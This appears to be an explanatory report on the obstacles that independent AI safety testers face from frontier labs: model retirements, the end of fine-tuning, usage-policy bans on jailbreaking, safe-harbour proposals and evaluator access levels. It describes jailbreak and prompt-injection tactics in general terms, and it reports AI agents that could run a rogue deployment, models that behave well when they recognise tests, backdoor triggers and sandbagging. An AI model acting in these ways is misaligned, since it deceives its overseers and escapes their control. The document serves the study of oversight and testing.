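OpenAI hasn't always kept to this policy. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027. As Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out, OpenAI gave three months' notice for models that seem to qualify for six, and it gave no reason. Customers couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or compliance.

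A startup might argue that OpenAI broke its contract, because the 2025 agreement guarantees that the service will match its documentation, and OpenAI's documentation site lists the notice periods. That argument is untested, and OpenAI could answer that the guarantee covers how the service works rather than how long each model lasts. The agreement offers a clearer remedy when an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the remedy is only the right to leave. The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, and must then give 30 days' notice of its own.

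Sixty days is a short time to move a safety product to a new model. If a filter screens a million messages a day and the new model wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them, the startup's clients would get 5,000 more false alarms a day. The startup therefore has to test the new model and adjust the filter before switching, and some clients may also want to approve the change.

A startup that buys a model through a cloud company can lose access earlier or later than one that buys directly from the lab. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models on its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. A developer asking about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found that Google's cloud documentation gave October 20, 2026, while the documentation for its direct API listed no shutdown date. Microsoft's Foundry service will retire 29 models between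 December 7, 2026 and January 31, 2027, and lists no replacement for 20 of them, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*.

### Tests that nobody can repeat

After a lab retires a closed model, outsiders usually can't check earlier findings about it. If a startup reports that the model leaked private data in 12% of attempts and the lab disputes the figure, nobody else can rerun the test to settle the dispute. Researchers also can't run a new test on the old model to see whether its successor is safer. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies when a model is retired.

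Once a model is retired, the best remaining evidence of how it behaved is whatever testers saved. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the forum's index showed no replies. A startup can protect itself by keeping complete transcripts, including the model's name and every setting. Others can then check how the startup scored the answers, but not whether the model would have given the same answers again.

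Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, cheap first step that keeps it possible to make old models available again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objected that the promise ends if the company does, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

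Storing a retired model's weights doesn't give testers access to it. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its app and, by request, on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally, but doesn't commit to doing the same for other models. The cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI's retirement policy includes no promise to preserve weights, although some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

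Testers need an old model only for long enough to repeat a test, so a lab could run each retired model for a week or two each year. That would cost much less than serving them all continuously.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Retirement is worse for a startup that has fine-tuned a model, because it loses the tuned version too. OpenAI is also closing the service that the startup could have used to tune a newer model. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027.

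Startups that can still fine-tune OpenAI's models have few left to train. A developer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses a grader. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, so reinforcement fine-tuning probably effectively ended more than two months before its official closing date. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, 2027, so a startup that trained a classifier on the last permitted day could use it for only eight days.

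OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for these models. Luna costs less per token than any of them, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow its answers and use more tokens, according to Digital Matters. Neither Luna nor GPT-6 Astra supports fine-tuning, so the startup would have to replace its training with written instructions and examples in each prompt. That may work well for simple policies, since newer models follow instructions better, but it is riskier for a classifier that learned subtle distinctions from thousands of examples.

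Other labs offer only a partial alternative. The developer who asked about Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was using a fine-tuned model on Google's Vertex AI, so Google still hosted such models, but it had already listed a retirement date for that one in its documentation. Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon in 2024, but it has since retired that model on its own platforms. A startup that needs to fine-tune a model and keep using it will probably need one with open weights.

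Some safety research also needs fine-tuning. A model may refuse a dangerous task it could do, or perform badly on purpose, and training it on the task can show what it can do. Without fine-tuning, an outside tester has to rely on prompts and may underestimate what a thief could do with stolen weights. Fine-tuning also lets researchers check whether customers could train away a model's safeguards. That check matters less once customers can't fine-tune the model, so ending access does remove one route to misuse.

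### Price changes

Labs can change prices faster than they retire models. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a new price takes effect 14 days after OpenAI posts it on its pricing page. A signed order form can set different terms, but a pay-as-you-go startup is unlikely to have one.

Anthropic appears to give customers 30 days' notice of price changes, but the contract is ambiguous. New rates take effect on the earlier of two dates, one tied to Anthropic posting them and the other to the customer receiving notice. The 30 days could apply to both dates or only to the posting, in which case Anthropic could charge the new price as soon as a customer receives notice. It is safer for a startup to plan for the second reading unless Anthropic agrees otherwise.

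Either period is short for a company that sells yearly subscriptions at a fixed price. If its API bill doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 a month when its customers' subscriptions have ten months left, it has to pay another $200,000 or switch models. Using several labs reduces this risk but means more changes to track. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a price change for Gemini 4 and the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3, all within 12 days.

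### Scarce computing power or deliberate pressure

An ordinary shortage of computing power explains most of these restrictions. Labs can't run every model for everyone, and Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones. The shortage would also explain why Fable 5.2 has a quarter of Opus 5.5's token limit on the Start tier.

When capacity is short, labs often favour customers who pay in advance. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprise customers capacity that stays available at peak times. Anthropic describes its published limits as maximums rather than guaranteed minimums, so a customer may get less. Small startups lose out as a result, even if no lab means to harm them.

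When a lab publishes a change and applies it to everyone, an outsider can be fairly confident that it isn't targeting one customer. The early retirement of GPT-4o may break OpenAI's policy, but retiring a model for everyone would be a very inefficient way to punish one critic. The end of fine-tuning also seems unlikely to have been aimed at one customer, since OpenAI decided whom to exclude first by how recently they had used the service.

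Negotiated capacity is much harder to judge. Large customers arrange their limits privately, so outsiders can't see whether a lab has cut one company's share and raised another's. A refusal to sell more capacity at any price, as in Windsurf's case, suggests a reason other than cost. A cut soon after a critical report does too, though the timing could be a coincidence. But a lab that really is short of capacity still has to choose which customers get less.

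OpenAI's API returns one error code when a customer's traffic grows too quickly and another when the model is overloaded. These codes are useful for fixing software, but they are poor evidence in a dispute because OpenAI's own system produces them.

A tester who suspects unfair treatment could ask a client on the same tier to send the same harmless requests at the same time. If the client's requests succeed and the tester's repeatedly fail, a general shortage isn't the cause. The cause might still be innocent, such as an automatic abuse filter reacting to the tester's earlier attacks. Only the lab's internal records could show whether someone decided to slow the tester down.

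## Rules against adversarial testing and proposals for a safe harbour

A red-teaming company can break a lab's usage policy by doing its job. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester has to ask it. If the model refuses, the tester rewords the question, invents a cover story or hides the request in a document, and keeps trying until something works or the budget runs out. To the lab, this looks like an attack. The lab's policy usually forbids both the request and attempts to get around the refusal, and the lab can suspend the account for a breach.

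### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (putting hostile instructions into a model's input). A revised version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The policy doesn't set out a procedure for testers to get authorisation.

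OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and threats. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited". It allows customers to use its models for evaluation and benchmarking, but that permission appears in a passage about training other models, so a startup would be taking a risk if it relied on that permission to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

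Some tests fall between the two rules. Suppose a startup sends a model 500 plainly worded questions about self-harm and counts the bad answers. The startup hasn't tried to defeat any safeguard, and its work is an evaluation in the ordinary sense, but it is also safety testing that OpenAI didn't ask for.

Google had a similar ban in early 2025. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

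Testers can also break the rules by how they use a model's outputs after a test. Anthropic's policy bars customers from using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation. This is broader than the competing-use clause in its commercial terms, because a filter trained on Claude's answers could breach the policy without competing with anything Anthropic sells. OpenAI's new policy forbids using or supplying outputs, including those from evaluations, as training material for models meant to replace its own. A testing company that works for several labs therefore has to keep transcripts of GPT's failures out of the training data it sells to the other labs. OpenAI's existing exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't sell still applies.

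### Testing with a model and testing the model

A security company might use Claude to look for holes in a bank's website, or it might try to defeat Claude's own safeguards. These activities need permission from different people.

For the website, the bank's permission is enough under Anthropic's policy. The section on hacking exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised, as well as work within an authorised bug bounty. But the exemption covers only that section. The ban on jailbreaking is in another, and only Anthropic can lift it.

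Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its scheme for vetted security customers, keeps the same separation. It now has three levels of access, and the middle one, Red Team Access, is for companies and in-house teams that mainly do offensive security work. A small testing firm without well-known credentials can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can show recent client work. That approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. The firm needs a second approval to use this access for clients, usually for a service in which its staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished reports.

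Neither approval allows the firm to attack Claude. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and the usage policy "still applies in full". A firm that Anthropic has approved to write exploits against a client's servers could still breach the policy by jailbreaking Claude.

Many safety startups face a harder case every week. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and hires a startup to attack it. If the startup tricks the chatbot into revealing another customer's balance, it has probably used prompt injection, and the bank can't authorise that on Anthropic's behalf. Using the bank's account doesn't avoid the problem, because the policy also binds the end users of products built on Claude, and any suspension would then affect the bank.

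The startup could argue that it defeated the bank's instructions rather than Anthropic's guardrails. That argument is good if the startup persuaded the chatbot to promise an unauthorised refund, but poor if it got the chatbot to write malware. Under OpenAI's policy, the startup could argue that the bank had solicited the test. OpenAI could reply that only OpenAI can solicit tests of its models. The policy doesn't settle which reading is correct.

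Neither lab is likely to enforce its rule against a bank for testing its own chatbot, and OpenAI's Promptfoo does this kind of testing. But a startup that does this testing still relies on the lab's tolerance, which the lab can withdraw without changing its policy.

### The 2024 proposal

Many companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and follow published rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed extending such promises to AI and adding protection against account suspension. The 23 researchers, many from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, also drew on an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media platforms.

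The researchers first reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue security researchers but kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, and the promises covered traditional security flaws rather than jailbreaks. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported any harmful outputs. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, though the researchers thought the scope was still unclear.

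Anyone could check these findings against the companies' documents, but the paper's account of how the rules affect research is much harder to check because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who delayed or narrowed their work for fear of losing an account, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder attacks over the most dangerous ones. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes. Much of the testing they knew of used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it on their own machines and had no account to lose.

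The paper relies on testimony from experienced people rather than a survey, and it doesn't report how many took part or how many shared each concern. It acknowledges that the sample leaves out researchers whom the rules had deterred altogether, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. The discussions could also overstate the problem, since the participants were colleagues arguing for a remedy. They are good evidence that some competent testers worried about suspension, but they can't show how much research went undone.

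The researchers also observed that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly, so the fear may have been greater than the risk, at least at OpenAI. But a startup whose product needs the account may decide against a test even if the chance of losing the account is small.

### Legal and technical protection

The paper proposes two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is uncertain whether either law covers tricking a chatbot, and a small company may not be able to afford a court case to find out.

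Under the proposed wording, the lab would treat good-faith research as authorised under the first law and bring no claim under the second. It would also waive, for that research only, any contract terms that forbid it. If somebody else sued the tester, the lab would say that the tester had acted in good faith. The lab would not be the only judge of good faith.

In return, the tester would stay within the agreed scope and avoid disrupting the service or touching other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

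A lab that has promised not to sue a tester can still close the tester's account, so the second commitment is a technical safe harbour. The lab would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it penalised wrongly. It would offer a transparent appeal and an access programme with independent review. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might be bad for the company.

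The technical commitment matters more to most startups because a lab seems unlikely to sue a small testing firm when it can stop the work by disabling an API key, at no cost and without a court order.

Neither commitment would protect a tester from prosecution. Commercial testers are at greater risk than academics, because some violations of section 1201 are crimes if committed wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

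The paper is less clear about whether startups should qualify. It adopts the Justice Department's idea of good faith, which depends on what testers do and how they use the results, and a paid tester could meet that standard. However, its detailed plan for avoiding suspensions relies on whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, such as a major university or a research group like AI2 or EleutherAI. A for-profit red-teaming company would have to persuade someone to add it to the list of recognised institutions.

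### Telling testers from attackers

One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would claim its protection too. A criminal who wants malware and a tester checking whether the model will write it may send the same prompts, and both will say they are researchers if the lab catches them.

Longpre and colleagues' answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the protection depends on what the person did, and a court can examine that afterwards. Someone who sold the malware or never reported the jailbreak has broken the conditions and gets no protection. The lab gives up very little, because it can still sue everyone it would most want to sue.

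Suspension is more difficult, because the lab has to act before it knows who is using the account. Suppose a lab flags 1,000 accounts in a month for jailbreaking, and 20 of them belong to real testers. If anyone could stop a suspension by claiming to be a tester, the 980 attackers would have a reason to do so, and the lab would have to investigate them all while their accounts stayed active.

Pre-registration would reduce that problem. Before starting, researchers would give the lab their names, affiliations and API key, along with the subjects they planned to test and a timetable. When the lab flagged an account, it would look for a matching registration. It could suspend an unregistered account immediately. For a registered one, it would check whether the violations matched the plan and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. If the lab still had concerns, it could suspend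 the account but would have to explain the decision to the researcher's institution.

This would be practical, because Anthropic already does something like it. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 requires people who test its infrastructure to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to each request. Its Cyber Verification Program checks identities and aims to decide on basic access in two days. However, reviews for Red Team Access are running past their two-week target because of high demand.

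Pre-registration has a drawback that the paper doesn't address. A lab that knows which API key belongs to a tester, and what the tester is looking for, could treat that key differently, for example by strengthening its safeguards or fixing the weakness for that key before the test. The tester would then publish a result that ordinary customers would not get. A tester could guard against this by repeating part of the test from a client's account, if the rules allowed it.

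The lab could also delegate the vetting. Universities, government bodies or civil society groups would receive API keys, decide which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse. The proposal includes a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

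Delegation would reduce the lab's control over who tests its models, but the lab would still choose the delegates. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a lab might pick only a few partners or leave out its critics. A university also has little reason to take responsibility for a startup's conduct, so professional bodies might be better delegates for commercial firms. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, which certifies security testers, as evidence for Red Team Access.

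If these checks failed, the tester could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer working to published criteria. The paper gives 30 days as an example of a fair deadline. That would be reasonable for an academic project, but a startup with a client waiting for a report might lose the contract while its appeal was pending.

Publishing a working jailbreak before the lab has fixed it can help people who would never have found it themselves. The confidentiality period is meant to reduce this danger. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) overstates the case for a safe harbour by arguing that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Those adversaries might take longer to find them. The original safe harbour paper was more careful, and called for more evidence on the trade-off between wider testing and misuse.

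Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies supported a safe harbour, but their lawyers saw no reason to take on a risk that the law didn't require them to take. Several companies indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

### From the open letter to HackerOne's framework

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Supporters also sought help from the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. A 2023 petition requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Longpre, Kapoor and Klyman backed an exemption that would cover safety research, as did the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner.

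In October 2024 the Office recommended against an exemption from section 1201. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them. This reasoning supports part of the researchers' case, because if the main obstacle is that a company can close an account, changing copyright law won't remove it. Klyman and colleagues had already warned that an exemption would not be enough by itself.

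In February 2025, a Stanford HAI brief found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Later that year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, again with Longpre as lead author, turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others.

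HackerOne cites that paper among the recommendations behind its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it launched on January 20. HackerOne customers that adopt this standard promise agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it (HackerOne, 2026). They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

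The framework improves on the labs' own promises in some ways. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older safe harbours usually left out. Under HackerOne's guidance, companies shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field, and the company can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

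HackerOne's AI safe harbour falls short of the 2024 paper's proposal, though. HackerOne describes it as protection against legal claims and doesn't promise that adopters will leave testers' accounts open. Each programme also chooses separately whether to adopt it. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for traditional security research by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

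Paid testers seem able to qualify. HackerOne's definition of good faith concerns the purpose of the testing and the care taken to avoid harm, and many people hunt for bugs on its platform for money. But the guidance doesn't address a company that tests a model for a client, or one that uses the results to build a product. A startup that turned successful attacks into training data for a filter it sells would have to argue that it was using them "primarily" to promote security or safety.

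The protection also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the bank with the Claude chatbot adopted the framework, it could promise not to sue the startup, but it couldn't waive Anthropic's usage policy.

### What the labs have adopted

No frontier lab appears to have publicly adopted HackerOne's AI framework. The launch announcement named Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 7, 2026, has a blank AI safe harbour field, so Anthropic had probably not adopted the framework by then. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the launch. OpenAI runs its newest public bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform.

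The labs have instead allowed particular kinds of testing through their own programmes. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 that accepts reports of safety and abuse risks, including some that wouldn't count as security vulnerabilities. This improves on the policies of 2024 because OpenAI is inviting the public to look for safety problems, so a test within the programme's scope can hardly be "unsolicited".

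The scope is narrower than a red-teaming company would like. OpenAI excludes ways around its content policy that have no "demonstrable safety or abuse impact" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*). A jailbreak that makes the model swear or give information that is easy to find with a search engine doesn't count. The rule is sensible for deciding which findings to reward but awkward for deciding who has permission to test, because testers often can't tell what a jailbreak will unlock until they try it.

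OpenAI picks the testers for its most sensitive safeguards. According to OpenAI, people apply to its biology bounty, and those it accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. They get clear permission to attack those safeguards but give up some control over what they can tell others.

Anthropic's main public bounty and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) both exclude jailbreaks. The policy rules out "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In both documents, Anthropic still invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but it does not promise to overlook how they found them.

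Anthropic allows attacks on some of its safeguards through separate programmes. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, starting with participants from an earlier round. By July 2026, the company's HackerOne programmes included bounties for flaws in its classifiers, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic also opened a programme for suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored that model after the government's order.

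Even the main bounty's legal promise, which covers only conventional security flaws, would suit a commercial tester badly. Anthropic still decides in its "sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith, a practice Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It also expects researchers to test solely to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, whereas a startup working for a bank would also be testing to report to the bank.

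The confidentiality rule makes this conflict worse, because researchers may not reveal a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic gives written permission. If the startup found a serious flaw in Anthropic's systems while testing the bank's chatbot, it would have to keep the flaw from its own client or give up the safe harbour. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. However, its policy sets no deadline, while the 2024 proposal has a fixed period.

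Researchers must also avoid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", as a program that tries thousands of attacks does. The rule makes sense for a website that too many requests might take offline, but it would make much less sense for a paid API with its own rate limits, if Anthropic ever extended the safe harbour to tests of its models.

A startup that wants firm permission therefore has to get it from each lab individually. OpenAI's policy allows case-by-case exceptions for particular partners, which may require written terms and apply only to the approved use. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it proposes to do and what safeguards it has. Anthropic's policy requires only "prior authorization", so a careful startup would get it in writing, with the models, accounts and kinds of attack specified. The lab being tested decides whether to give permission, and companies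 it already hires can presumably get it more easily than new companies or those it expects to be critical.

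## Research-access programmes and agreements with outside evaluators

Labs give many researchers small amounts of free API credit and give a few evaluators early or deeper access to their models. The credits come with almost no extra rights, and some credit programmes exclude companies. Evaluators with their own agreements can learn much more, but the lab decides whom to invite and on what terms.

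### Free credits for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months and work on any publicly available model. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* invites applications from researchers at academic institutions or other research organisations, and from nonprofits that do research, but doesn't mention for-profit companies. A safety startup could argue that it is a research organisation, but OpenAI especially wants to help researchers with little money, so a venture-funded company would probably not be its first choice.

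The grant would cover only 500 of the 10,000 attempts in a $20,000 evaluation. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and then takes four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so a researcher who just misses one review could wait more than four months.

OpenAI doesn't extend grants, though researchers can apply for new ones. It also ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who leaves a university to found a testing company can't take them.

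OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming among the subjects it wants to fund through the programme, but it warns applicants that its usage policy still applies and tells anyone it suspends by mistake to appeal through its help centre. A grant holder might argue that the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" doesn't cover their research because OpenAI solicited it, but that argument wouldn't help with the separate ban on circumventing safeguards.

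OpenAI also asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy*. In it, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses in its models, but says that where a publication concerns security or misuse, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". It doesn't specify those actions. OpenAI may only mean that it would fix the flaw, but a cautious researcher could worry about losing their account.

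Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for AI safety and alignment research, but only for public models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to it. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which compared several companies' programmes, participants have to follow the usage policy and reapply for further support. A startup should ask Anthropic whether it qualifies before planning a project around these credits.

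Anthropic has been more generous to scientists who use Claude than OpenAI is to researchers who study its models. Its AI for Science programme has offered academics and nonprofits up to $20,000 in credits over six months. According to the programme's help page, participants get no exemption from the usage policy for red teaming, and Anthropic acts when an organisation's rate of violations passes a threshold. A biology lab might trip a filter a few times in 1,000 prompts, but a team testing jailbreaks could trip one with most of its prompts.

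Google's equivalent, the Gemini Academic Program, offers credits and higher rate limits. Only people at academic institutions or academic research organisations can apply, according to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, so a for-profit startup can't. Google reviews applications monthly and can remove access at its discretion. Google says its separate research credits for cloud computing also excluded for-profit institutions in 2024.

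Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes they reviewed renews automatically, and that no company's programme has public rules on what researchers may publish. OpenAI is a partial exception on the second point, because its application page links to its publication policy. But a researcher who has found a way to misuse GPT would learn little from that policy about what OpenAI will do.

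A startup that can pay its own API bill loses little without these credits, except for Google's higher rate limits. It needs a separate agreement to test a model before release. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

### Agreements with evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has described its access in the most detail. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models in early 2026 and see nonpublic information, such as how the companies themselves use those models. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

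METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies could decide which pieces of their nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control", according to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says had required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

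METR used this freedom to report that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on labs for access and still criticise them.

METR's pilot is weaker evidence about reports on a single lab, because its public report spread the criticism across four competitors and no company had to face it alone. Labs also had the right to withhold evidence. If a lab refuses to release the only evidence for a claim, METR may have to drop the claim or ask readers to take it on trust. METR warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

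METR also does narrower work. It says it reviewed the automated-research section of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A review like the one in May requires less access than a full assessment because the lab makes the argument and the evaluator looks for mistakes in it, but the lab also decides which evidence to start from.

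Most evaluators have had much less time than they need for a full assessment. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests. An evaluator could check this by building less recognisable tests, but that is hard to do in a few days.

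Some evaluators have had longer access. The Future of Life Institute asked labs for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release, and the answers included more than two weeks and more than three weeks (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). These were the labs' longest periods, so evaluators may usually have had less time.

Another survey question was about who controls publication. The possible answers ranged from evaluators publishing without approval once the model was released, to evaluators publishing after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the findings, to the company publishing the report itself. A startup that can publish without approval can show future clients a critical report, but if the lab publishes instead, the startup may have only a paragraph in a system card to show them.

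Apollo and the security startup Irregular don't appear to have published their contracts with the labs, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab could edit or block the evaluators' findings. A lab might reasonably want to check a report for trade secrets or for instructions that would help an attacker. The same review would also let the lab dispute the conclusions, and a small company hoping for more work may not argue back very hard.

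An evaluator that wants deeper access also has to convince the lab that it can keep secrets and run tests safely. METR (2026) describes how it protects confidential information. After incidents in outside cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Tighter rules seem justified, but a five-person startup will find it harder than a large evaluator to build a secure testing environment.

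METR also helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including enough time and technical access, and freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and present their results. A startup could ask a lab to write these conditions into its contract. The lab could refuse, but the startup would be asking for terms that other evaluators already recognise.

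### What an evaluator can see

Two evaluators who say they "had access" to a model may have had very different kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing, and combine them into three Access Levels.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, and versions without safety training or filters | Instructions the lab gives the model, risky subjects in its training data, and how well its safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
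| 2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each token, and the probabilities it assigns to tokens | Also how the lab ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also the model's internal activity, and direct access to the filters | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

A startup that buys ordinary API access doesn't reach even Level 1. It has black-box access, but only with the lab's safeguards on and only after the model is public. At Level 1, the evaluator can switch the filters off and test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. That would solve much of the problem refusals cause, because the evaluator could see whether the model lacks an ability or is only refusing to use it.

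Even at Level 1, an evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a model reveals a password in one attempt out of 1,000. An evaluator who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no leak, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

At Level 2, the evaluator can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. If the password consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5% in turn, the chance that it writes the whole password is

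0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

The evaluator can therefore measure the risk without waiting for the leak to happen, but the method covers only the exact wording the evaluator checks. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so the evaluator still has to average over many attempts.

Google used to suggest on its research page that academics fine-tune Gemini and study its log-probabilities. A copy of the page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that Google had removed both suggestions by June 2026. The features may still exist elsewhere in Google's products.

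Backdoors are even harder to find with black-box tests. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, such as a phrase slipped into its training data. If the trigger is any sequence of three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. An evaluator who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to test them all. At Level 3, the evaluator can look at the model's internal activity and calculate which changes to a prompt push it towards bad behaviour. This is much better than guessing, though it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will find the trigger.

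Internal access may also help reveal sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. A black-box evaluator sees the same wrong answer whether the model can't do a task or is failing on purpose. Some researchers have had success with internal methods on open-weight models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full internal access on a closed model, so its benefits for closed models were still untested.

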